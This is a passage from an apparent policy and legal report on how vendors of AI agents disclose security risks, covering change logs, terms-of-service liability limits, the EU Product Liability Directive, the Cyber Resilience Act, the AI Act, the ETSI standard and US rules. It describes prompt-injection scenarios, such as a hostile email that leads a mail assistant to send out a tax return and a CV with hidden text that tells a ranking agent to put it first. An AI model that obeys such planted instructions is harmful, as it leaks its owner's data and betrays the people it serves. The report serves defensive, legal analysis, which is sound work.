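The notice matters most for the third flaw because a stolen API key, which is a password that programs use, keeps working until its owner replaces it. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a thief could use the key to read, alter and delete a whole team's files stored with Anthropic. Someone who reads the CVE record can check when they updated, remember whether they opened any unfamiliar projects before then, and replace the key.

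Anthropic waited between 3 and 24 days after each fix before giving notice. A short wait is sensible because it lets automatic updates reach most people before attackers learn what to look for, but that reason doesn't justify never giving notice.

### A form for the change log

When a vendor repairs a control, the wording of the promise often stays the same. A log of wording changes alone would have had no entry for either of Guan's flaws, so the form also has to record any period when the product did not work as promised. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the vendor should add a dated correction and leave the original in place.

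The first example below uses Anthropic's published facts about auto mode, and the second is for the mail assistant's invented calendar flaw.

| Field | A changed default | A repaired control |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced 7 August 2026, in effect from 14 August | Fixed 9 November 2026, published 16 November |
| Old promise | Claude Code asks you before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. | No mail reaches a stranger until you confirm the address. Calendar invitations broke this promise. |
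| New promise | Claude Code makes most edits in your working folder without asking. A classifier reviews most other actions and can miss dangerous ones. | The same promise. The address check now covers invitations. |
| Affected versions | 2.1.228 or later on macOS and Linux, 2.1.233 or later on Windows, on paid individual and Team plans | 4.2 and 4.3, released from 20 October 2026, if you had turned the calendar on |
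| Action needed | Set Manual mode as your default if you want to keep approving actions. Review high-stakes changes to production systems yourself. | Update to 4.4. Look for invitations to people you don't know, sent while you were using 4.2 or 4.3, and change any password that appears in them. |

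## Writing the terms of service: who pays when an accepted risk comes true

In the mail assistant's entry on replies to contacts, the vendor tells owners that they bear the consequences of what a contact learns. The vendor is both disclosing a risk and trying to shift any resulting loss to the owner. A company can do either without the other. For example, a bank can warn customers about card fraud and still refund the victims, and a software company can disclaim all responsibility without describing any risks.

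A vendor can disclose an accepted risk with just a clear sentence in the right place, but shifting the cost to the customer requires a contract term that courts will enforce. US and EU law limit such terms differently.

### What OpenAI's label does to the warranty

A warranty is a promise about a product that gives the customer a legal claim if the promise turns out to be false. OpenAI notes on its help page about Elevated Risk labels that it offers labelled features on an "early access basis", outside its standard representations and warranties. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI supplies early-access features "as-is", does not warrant that a user's content will be secure, and excludes these features from any indemnity (a duty to cover a customer's legal claims).

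Consumers lose very little when a service is labeled beta, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) already offer the whole service "as is" and disclaim any promise that content will be secure. Businesses had more to lose under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, which has since been replaced. In that version, OpenAI warranted that its services would conform in all material respects to their documentation, but it accepted no liability for beta services and disclosed that they had not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services.

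Under a warranty like that, the documentation defines what the customer can claim for. If the mail assistant's vendor documents that no reply reaches a stranger without confirmation, a business customer has a claim when one does. But the customer has no claim when a contact obtains old invoices if the vendor documented that this might happen, because the product worked as described. Disclosing a risk can therefore shift its cost to the business customer, even if the entry doesn't mention money.

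### What consumers agree to

Since November, OpenAI's service terms have included a section on its personal agents, called Dots, and similar features. Users are responsible for supervising these agents appropriately and for the actions they take, the content they share and the purchases they make on the user's behalf. OpenAI tells users to raise any purchase errors promptly with their bank or payment provider, but the bank may not help. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. Both companies could therefore assign the same loss to a customer they share.

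Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for everything Claude does for them, and tell them not to rely on its actions without independently confirming them. That advice is hard to follow when people leave an agent running for hours. Anthropic excludes liability even for direct damages as far as the law allows, while OpenAI excludes only indirect ones. Anthropic also requires consumers to indemnify it against claims arising from their use of the service, whereas OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. If Claude leaked a friend's medical letter from someone's mailbox and the friend sued Anthropic, the company could try to recover its costs from the mailbox's owner.

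Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, a comparison of consumer terms collected in April 2026, adds Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. In all four cases the terms leave most of the risk with the user, and paying for a subscription makes no material difference. Three of the companies limit their total liability as follows:

| Vendor and date of terms | Limit | Free user | Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year |
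|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Google, May 2024 | Twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |

These limits apply only as far as local law permits, and the terms change. *Provision record* (ConductAtlas, 2026), from an archive of companies' terms, shows that Anthropic had a newer version of its terms by 21 October.

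One argument for low limits is that a company charging $20 a month can't insure every mailbox against every loss, and a higher limit would raise the price for people who keep nothing valuable in theirs. But a $120 limit would barely cover an afternoon spent replacing stolen passwords, so in practice the consumer carries almost all the risk. Loyal Agents points out that a company building on one of these models can promise its own customers more than the model's supplier does.

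### When a warning protects the seller

American contract law gives sellers wide freedom to disclaim warranties. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller can usually exclude implied warranties by using conspicuous wording or the phrase "as is". This is why so many terms of service print the disclaimer in capital letters. Courts differ on how far the code applies to software supplied online.

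A specific factual promise is harder to disclaim. Under the same code, a disclaimer has no effect if it cannot reasonably be reconciled with an express warranty. A customer might, for example, cite Anthropic's old claim that Claude Code's writing was "strictly confined" to the project folder. The customer might still lose, because terms often include a clause making them the entire agreement, which makes it harder to rely on a help page.

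Product liability law can apply whatever the contract contains, and it treats a missing warning and a bad design as separate faults. In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the seller should have given a reasonable warning about a foreseeable danger, so an adequate warning defeats the claim. In a design claim, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and a warning may not be enough to defeat the claim. According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a seller that can reasonably design out a risk should do so rather than leave a significant part of it in place and warn about it.

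The Supreme Court of Texas took this view in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* in 1998. A mechanic fitted a tyre to a wheel of the wrong size, despite a prominent label warning against it, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the jury had evidence of a safer design. Some states have kept closer to an older rule, under which a seller may assume that people will read and heed an adequate warning.

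The mail assistant's vendor can't rule out inaccurate summaries without removing the summary feature, so a clear warning may be the best protection available. Automatic replies are harder to defend with a warning, because the vendor already has a setting that only saves drafts. A claimant could argue that this setting should have been the default.

The vendor would reply that owners could have chosen the safer setting. New York's highest court considered a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), where a bus company had decided not to buy an optional reversing alarm. Under the court's test, the seller avoids liability if the buyer knows the product and the option well, the product is reasonably safe without the option in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks and benefits. An administrator deciding whether to turn on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode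 resembles that bus company much more than a home user who has never heard of prompt injection does.

However, these design rules may never apply to most data leaks. American product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. When the loss is purely financial, courts generally limit customers to claims under their contracts, with exceptions that vary by state.

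### What courts have decided about AI

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares. The correct rule was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The ruling does not bind American courts, but it is a warning to vendors that hope to rely on a help page to correct a misleading label in their product.

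In May 2025, before any trial, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used before his suicide. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

Both cases were about what a chatbot told its user, not about an agent redirected by a stranger's text. American courts still appear not to have settled who pays for the harm such an agent causes. Arbitration may delay an answer, because an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent. OpenAI's American consumers agree to bring disputes individually to a private arbitrator unless they opt out within 30 days or use a small claims court.

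### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon give some consumers a claim that no terms of service can remove. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. A person harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

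The new rules apply to products first marketed on or after 9 December 2026. Many summaries give the wrong starting date. The original text covered products marketed after 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this in May to products marketed after 8 December. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products, but a product that is substantially modified, including through a software update, counts as new. A later update that lets the mail assistant pay bills could therefore bring an old product under the new rules if the vendor had not foreseen the change in its first risk assessment.

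EU countries must also write the directive into national law by 9 December (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Austria seems likely to miss that deadline, because its government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If a country is late, a consumer generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not give the consumer all the protection the directive requires.

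The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so a claim based only on a wrong answer may fail where a claim about a harmful action would succeed. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for its defects and cannot refer injured customers to the volunteers who wrote it. If the mail assistant's vendor builds in a defective component from another company, the customer can claim the full amount from either company.

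**Defects and cybersecurity.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A security weakness can make a product defective, and a criminal's exploitation of the weakness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Liability may be reduced if the victim was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update. As long as the manufacturer controls the software, it is also responsible for defects caused by its updates or by a lack of the security updates needed to keep the product safe.

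Warnings count as part of how a company presents its product, but a company can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes machinery users make through lack of concentration. The same reasoning could easily apply to someone approving their fiftieth permission prompt of the day.

The directive doesn't settle whether susceptibility to prompt injection is a defect. A vendor could argue that the public can't expect protection that no company is able to provide. A claimant could reply that people expect a stranger's email to be unable to delete their photographs, and that a confirmation step enforced in code would have prevented the deletion. The claimant has the better argument wherever such a control was practical. A safer product or a later update doesn't prove a defect on its own, so a vendor can introduce a feature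 like Lockdown Mode without conceding that its ordinary mode is defective.

**People and losses.** Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. These include death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The table applies the rules on property and data to agents acting on a hostile message:

| What the agent does | Can the owner claim under the directive? |
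|---|---|
| Turns off the heating, so that pipes burst and ruin the furniture | Yes, if the product was defective |
| Deletes the only copy of the family photographs | Yes, if the product was defective, including the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes photographs that the owner can download again free of charge | Probably not, because there may be no material loss |
| Deletes a spreadsheet used for both household and freelance accounts | No, because any professional use excludes data |
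| Sends the photographs to a thief | No, because a leak is not destruction or corruption |
| Transfers €4,000 to a thief | No, because this is a purely financial loss |

The last two rows show a serious gap, because leaks and thefts are the harms vendors most often mention when they warn about prompt injection. The directive does not affect claims under other laws, including data protection law.

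Contract terms cannot exclude or limit liability under the directive, and national laws cannot cap it. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI EU Terms of Use* quotes a clause from the July 2026 version that excludes damages for loss of data. That clause could not defeat a consumer's claim under the directive for deleted photographs.

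### One email, two victims

Suppose Anna pays 20 dollars or euros a month, depending on where she lives, for a mail assistant. A thief takes over the email account of one of her contacts and sends her a message that misleads the assistant into replying with her tax return and a scan of her passport. The thief uses them to commit a fraud that costs her 4,000 in the same currency. The vendor had published this risk, and its liability limit for consumers is the same as Anthropic's.

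In the United States, Anna has no strong claim under the contract, because the vendor never promised to prevent this and disclaimed all warranties. If she won on the contract, the limit would let her recover only $120 of her $4,000. The rules on purely financial loss would hinder a claim for negligence or defective design. State privacy law may help more. In California, victims of some data breaches can claim the greater of their actual losses and a statutory sum of up to roughly $800 if a business covered by the law failed to maintain reasonable security. Contract terms can't waive that right. Anna would still have to show that her assistant's reply counts as such a breach and that the vendor's security was unreasonable.

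In the EU, the new directive gives Anna nothing for the leak itself. She has a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets her seek compensation for the money and her distress if the vendor broke its rules. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the company in charge of the data has to prove its security measures were appropriate, though a breach does not by itself prove they were inadequate. It also held that fear of misuse can count as damage. The published risk entry could hurt the vendor, because it shows the vendor knew of the danger and chose to leave automatic replies on by default.

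The same message then reaches an architecture firm, whose assistant sends out a client's confidential drawings. The client cancels a project worth 300,000. The firm paid the vendor 6,000 over the past year, under terms like those in OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement.

In the United States, the firm first has to show that the vendor broke a promise. The documentation listed this risk, so there is no breach of warranty. If the reply had instead got past the address check and reached a stranger, the vendor would have breached the warranty, but the agreement excludes lost profits unless the vendor was grossly negligent, broke its security commitments or breached confidentiality. Even if the vendor broke those security commitments, the firm could recover at most $6,000 of its $300,000 loss unless the vendor had been grossly negligent or acted wilfully. If the feature was in beta, the firm could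 recover nothing under the agreement.

The firm can't claim under the EU directive either, because it is not a natural person. The GDPR provides compensation for people whose personal data was misused, not for companies that lose drawings. The firm therefore depends on its contract and on any national rules against unfair terms between businesses. If the drawings came with the client's home address and financial details, the client might have a GDPR claim against the firm.

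A company in this position should negotiate before it buys, because no realistic subscription fee will bring the ordinary liability limit close to the value of its clients' work. It could ask for a higher limit for leaks that break a documented promise, and keep its most valuable files out of the agent's reach.

### Would more liability produce better disclosure?

Politicians in the US and Europe want AI companies to bear more of these losses. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent harm. In Europe, the withdrawal of a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, left gaps that Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in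 *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The Parliament's members are divided over bringing such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

Liability could improve disclosure because a vendor that has to pay for harm saves money whenever a clear warning helps a user avoid it. The EU directive also makes secrecy less useful. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor fails to do so. A vendor can defend itself by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the vendor itself knew. Keeping quiet about prompt injection would not help it prove that.

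The opposing argument is that publishing a risk is also an admission, because a dated entry proves that the vendor knew of the danger. In many American states, a jury can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a serious danger. Specific documentation can also create warranties. A cautious lawyer might prefer "AI can make mistakes" to an entry with an attack success rate, since the vague sentence is harder to use against the company.

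This second argument is strongest where liability depends on what the vendor knew or promised. A vendor that has to pay regardless of what it knew has less reason to stay silent. Liability for broken promises can also make wording more precise. When Anthropic replaced "strictly confined" with a description of which tools ask for permission, it gave users more information even though it promised less. Still, both arguments are predictions about how companies will respond to incentives, and the EU directive will be a poor test of them for AI agents because it doesn't cover most leaks.

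Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by protecting some disclosures. In American federal courts, claimants generally can't use a repair or new warning made after an accident to prove that the product was already defective. This rule encourages companies to fix things promptly, but it doesn't protect a vendor that discloses a risk before anybody is hurt, which is the disclosure users need most.

### Terms that match the security contract

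The mail assistant's vendor promised to "answer for" any reply that leaves without approval while automatic replies are off. If its terms then limit all liability to $120, that promise is nearly worthless. The vendor could write this instead:

> **If we break a security promise.** If a reply is sent without your approval while automatic replies are off, we will pay your proven losses up to $10,000, including money stolen using information in the reply. Our general limit on liability does not apply.
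>
> **If a published risk comes true.** If one of your contacts obtains private information through an automatic reply, we do not pay for the loss unless the law requires it. You can prevent this by turning automatic replies off.
>
> **Your legal rights.** Nothing here limits a right that the law does not allow us to limit. You do not have to cover our costs if somebody attacks your assistant.

The first clause costs the vendor little if the control works. Suppose the vendor has 200,000 customers and a bug harms 50 of them in a year, with an average loss of $2,000. The vendor would pay $100,000, or 50 cents per customer. But one bug can affect many mailboxes on the same day, and 20,000 claims at the maximum would total $200 million. The vendor would need insurance or a published limit on its total payments for each incident. In the EU, that limit could not apply to claims under the directive.

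## Meeting the legal duties to inform users

Nothing has yet required the mail assistant's vendor to publish its security contract. In the EU this will start to change in December 2027, when companies that sell software will have to tell users about some security risks, and makers of certain AI systems will have to give their business customers similar information. As of December 2026, the only such duty in force is to tell users about attacks and serious incidents that have already happened. In Britain and the United States, vendors are subject mostly to voluntary standards and the general rule that a company's claims must be true.

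### What the Cyber Resilience Act makes vendors tell users

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Free products count too if a company supplies them commercially. Under Annex II of the act, the manufacturer has to give users, among other things:

- the product's intended purpose, the security environment the manufacturer provides, and the product's security properties
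- any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, in intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse
- a single point of contact for reporting vulnerabilities, and the place to find the manufacturer's disclosure policy
- the date when security support ends
- instructions for secure setup and use, for installing updates and for removing data

The duty to describe risky circumstances comes close to requiring a list of accepted risks. The mail assistant's entry on replies to contacts would largely satisfy this duty because it describes the harm and names the setting that exposes the owner to it. Annex II does not require the attack success rate or the statement of who bears the loss.

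How much a vendor has to disclose depends on the definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A product's intended purpose includes uses the company promotes in its sales material, so a vendor that advertises agents working in the background, as Google did with Antigravity, would have to consider the risks of unsupervised agents. Foreseeable misuse includes predictable human behaviour. Anthropic's study with paid testers showed that people approve dangerous commands, so vendors can no longer call this unforeseeable.

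The word "significant" favours the vendor because it limits the duty to risks with a high likelihood of an incident that could do severe harm. A vendor that wants to publish very little will probably argue that an attack with a 0.5% success rate is unlikely to work. This is a poor argument for a popular product, since an attacker can send the same message to thousands of mailboxes.

The information must be clear and understandable, and users must be able to consult it for at least ten years. A web page is enough, so the act doesn't require vendors to show users a warning in the product when they make a choice.

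Manufacturers must also write a risk assessment that considers how people will use the product, where it will run and which assets need protection. These details make up much of a threat model. However, the assessment belongs in the technical documentation, which the manufacturer keeps for the authorities, so users have no right to read it.

### Selling a product with a known weakness

Under the same act, companies must supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with secure default settings. A vulnerability is any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practice. Read literally, this requirement would ban most AI agents. For example, the mail assistant's vendor has reported that six of 1,200 attacks succeeded, which is evidence of a known exploitable vulnerability.

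The literal reading is probably wrong, because these requirements apply "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the general standard is a level of security appropriate to the risks. A vendor therefore has a reasonable defence if it cannot remove prompt injection but has limited the damage with enforced controls. That defence is weaker if the vendor has built such a control but leaves it off by default, as the mail assistant's vendor does with its drafts-only setting.

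Regulators and courts will have to settle how strictly to apply the rule. A very strict reading could discourage vendors from measuring their products' weaknesses.

### Fixes and attacks in progress

Manufacturers will have to repair vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, and generally provide security updates for free. Support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Once a fix is available, manufacturers must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and effects, the affected product and what users should do. They may delay publication in justified cases, but only until users have been able to install the fix.

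A vendor bound by these rules would have to tell users when it repaired a flaw. Anthropic did not tell users when it repaired the second sandbox flaw that Guan criticised. The duty would apply even if the flaw were in a library, because the rules also cover a product's components.

These duties start on 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt until the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but an agent that gains new tools every few weeks is unlikely to stay exempt for long. Vendors can release unfinished software for testing if they limit the test period and display a clear notice that the software doesn't comply. Calling a feature "beta" while selling it for everyday work would not meet those conditions.

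Article 14, on reporting, has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers older products. Suppose the mail assistant's vendor learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a thief has been exploiting a flaw in the address check to collect invoices. The vendor must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must send all three to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first two deadlines are the same for severe incidents, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

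The vendor must also inform affected users, and sometimes all users, and where necessary tell them how to protect themselves. The act sets no deadline in hours for this, but the response team can inform users itself if the vendor is too slow.

A flaw counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not meet this definition, so the researchers' reports on Antigravity would not have triggered the duty by themselves.

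It is harder to say whether a vendor must report theft through a risk it has accepted. The act makes no exception for behaviour that a vendor has disclosed or considers intended, and "susceptibility" fairly describes a model's weakness to prompt injection. The vendor would be wise to report the first theft that exploits this weakness. It is less clear whether every later theft by the same route needs its own report.

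Notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability under the act. This should reassure lawyers who worry that every disclosure is an admission, but the protection does not explicitly cover what the company tells its customers. From December 2027, fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor that ignores the rules may also face claims under the Product Liability Directive.

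### Services that exist only in the cloud

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a software product and to any remote processing that the manufacturer designs or commissions and that the product needs for one of its functions. It covers a phone app and the maker's own servers that the app relies on, but generally not a service that people use only through a website.

The act can therefore cover an assistant's phone app but not the same assistant in a browser tab. Claude Code, which developers install on their computers, appears to be covered, as do ChatGPT's mobile app and OpenAI's Atlas browser. Browsers are also on a list of "important" products that face stricter conformity checks. Someone who opens ChatGPT on the web may get none of the information listed in Annex II, although a hostile document could do them the same harm.

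The mail assistant's vendor buys its model from another company. If the model runs on the supplier's cloud, that cloud service probably falls outside the act, because the vendor neither designed it nor controls its development. The vendor still has to make its own mail program secure enough to cope when malicious input manipulates the model.

Medium-sized and large cloud providers come under a separate EU directive, NIS 2. It requires them to manage their security risks and report significant incidents, but has no equivalent of Annex II.

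The act may not cover OpenClaw's maintainers either, because publishing free software without making money from it is not a commercial activity under these rules. But a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product takes on the duties of a manufacturer.

### The AI Act applies to fewer products

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires more detailed information for a smaller group of systems. Its Articles 13 and 15 apply to providers of "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components of regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring. An ordinary mail assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

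An agent that ranks job applications would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. An applicant might hide text in a CV telling the agent to put that CV first. Article 15 requires the provider to make the system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its output, with protection, where appropriate, against inputs crafted to make the model fail. Article 13 requires the provider to give the employer instructions for use that include the level of cybersecurity the provider has tested and the employer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect it.

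A provider could meet this duty by publishing an attack success rate, and none of the other rules comes as close to requiring one. But the provider could probably describe the level of security another way. The instructions are also only for "deployers", meaning those who use a system for work. Article 13 does not require providers to inform the other applicants, who lose out if the attack succeeds, or people who use an AI system at home.

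A vendor should also state whether its general assistant is meant for high-risk uses. An employer that uses an ordinary mail assistant to rank applicants can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The employer would then need security information that the vendor may never have prepared.

Articles 13 and 15 do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation, 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for those systems as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into other products, it is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly so that companies would have the necessary technical standards first, according to Danish Standards'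 *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

If a high-risk system is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, its provider won't have to prove its security twice. The system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the provider's declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary protection.

Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to give documentation of their models' capabilities and limitations to businesses that build on them. The mail assistant's vendor can use this documentation to write its security contract, but the model's maker doesn't have to show it to the vendor's customers.

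### The UK code and the ETSI standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification based on it that April and a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December. The standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

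Both the code and the standard distinguish developers, who create or adapt an AI system, from system operators, who deploy it. If a developer finds a security threat it cannot resolve, it has to tell the operators, who have to tell end-users. The message should describe the risk in detail, its potential impact and what users can do about it. This duty is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring an accepted-risk list, and for most agents prompt injection would be the first entry.

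Read strictly, however, the duty covers only threats the developer *cannot* resolve. The mail assistant's vendor could remove the danger from replies by saving them all as drafts, but it keeps sending them automatically because customers like the feature. The vendor might therefore claim that it has nothing to disclose. ETSI also requires operators to highlight limitations and potential failure modes, which should cover this case, though in less detail.

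The ETSI standard also requires companies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, and operators to explain security-relevant updates to users without being asked. Operators must also tell users before updating a model, so a company that moves subscribers to a new model, as Anthropic did on 9 November, would need to give notice first. The Cyber Resilience Act has no rule this specific.

Test results are less likely to reach users. ETSI recommends that developers share the findings of their security tests with operators, but doesn't ask operators to pass them on to users. An operator that knows the attack success rate could therefore meet the standard without telling the person whose mailbox is at risk.

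None of this is law. ETSI uses "shall" to set a condition for claiming to meet the standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the document and withdraw conflicting standards, but that deadline didn't bind vendors. A large customer can make the standard binding on a vendor by writing it into a purchase contract.

### What American law asks for

No general federal law in the United States requires the vendor of a consumer agent to publish the agent's security limits. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

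In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption for video meetings while holding keys that could have let it access them. Zoom settled and accepted an order that bans misleading security claims and requires a security programme. Some claims about AI agents are also specific enough to be true or false, such as "No mail reaches a stranger until you confirm the address". A vendor that promised to block every prompt injection with a model-level defence would risk a similar complaint.

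Saying nothing is usually safer for the vendor, because silence is deceptive mainly when it makes some other statement misleading. The FTC can also call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Disclosure can help the vendor here, because owners are better able to avoid a harm if they know about the danger and have a setting to prevent it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

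Federal work on agent security has so far produced advice and voluntary standards, which vendors can ignore without breaking the law. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, and named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. A month later it started an initiative on standards for agents. American cyber agencies also contributed to the joint guidance that recommends agents only for low-risk tasks.

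The White House has concentrated on the most advanced models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting them before release. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Even if the framework is good, customers can't use a review whose criteria they aren't allowed to read.

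On 29 September the president and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories expect these layers to give customers and the public confidence that the technology is working as intended.

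As reported, though, the accord doesn't require the companies to tell customers anything. The auditors report to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish their findings. The controls cover dangerous capabilities and models that break into systems, so they may well make agents safer. But a customer who hears only that an auditor was satisfied still won't know whether to turn off automatic replies.

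The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. Each is to announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). This is the only commitment on the list that users might see, but a roadmap for controls doesn't describe a product's risks. The administration's AI task force has also told the companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but a report to the government doesn't necessarily reach customers.

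### The rules side by side

The table shows which parts of a security contract each rule requires a company to disclose. "US federal rules" means the FTC's powers and the White House accord.

| Part of the contract | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | UK code and ETSI standard | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Reporting duties in force, the rest from 11 December 2027 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, for high-risk systems only | Voluntary | FTC powers in force, accord voluntary |
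| Trust boundary | Partly, as "security properties" | Partly, as limits and human oversight | Partly, as limitations and failure modes | No, but any claim must be true |
| Threat model | Written, but only for authorities | Risk analysis written, but not for users | Written, but not for users | No |
| Accepted risks | Circumstances that may cause significant risks | Circumstances that may affect security, for deployers | Threats the developer cannot resolve | No |
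| Attack success rate | No | Partly, as the tested level of cybersecurity | No | No |
| Reporting channel | Yes | Provider's contact details only | Yes | No |
| Updates | Advisories and the end date of support | Maintenance and software updates | Security updates, and notice of new models | No |
| Who bears the loss (**no rule requires this**) | No | No | No | No |
| What would end an accepted risk (**no rule requires this**) | No | No | No | No |
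| Dated record of changes to promises (**no rule requires this**) | No | No | No | No |

Several rules require a company to write a full threat model, but none requires it to publish one. An organisation buying an AI agent can ask for the unpublished parts before signing a contract. Consumers can't negotiate, so they depend on vendors publishing more than the law requires.

A vendor that sells the same assistant as an app and a website could publish a full contract for one and almost nothing for the other, but it would do better to use one document for both. The text would need only small changes, and customers would not have to work out which law protects them.

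### Does disclosure help attackers?

Vendors have good reason to object that publishing all this could help attackers. A thief could learn from the mail assistant's entry on contacts that it may be worth breaking into a contact's email account, and from its boundary table which defences depend on the model. Attackers benefit from knowing their target, which probably helps explain why Gray Swan's stronger attacker did so well on scenarios it had already practised on.

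EU lawmakers accepted part of this objection. They let manufacturers delay disclosing details of a repaired flaw, and they let national response teams hold back sensitive notifications from one another in exceptional cases.

A vendor can reasonably delay disclosing a known issue until a fix ends the danger, but an accepted risk has no fix to wait for, so the vendor would have to keep it secret for as long as the feature exists. Meanwhile, attackers can buy the product and test which hostile messages work, an experiment few owners would try on their own mailbox. Secrecy therefore hurts owners more than attackers. Similarly, people who forged email senders knew about the weakness in SMTP before its specification described it.

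The vendor can still withhold some details. An enforced control should work even if attackers know how it operates, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Model-level defences don't meet that standard, so the vendor has good reason not to publish the attacks that succeeded or the exact settings of its detectors. Owners don't need those details, but they do need to know that a contact could obtain their old invoices and that turning off automatic replies prevents it.

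Whether to publish the success rate is harder to decide. From a rate of 0.5%, an attacker can estimate that each success will take roughly 200 attempts. An administrator can make the same estimate and look for the 199 or so failed attempts in the logs.

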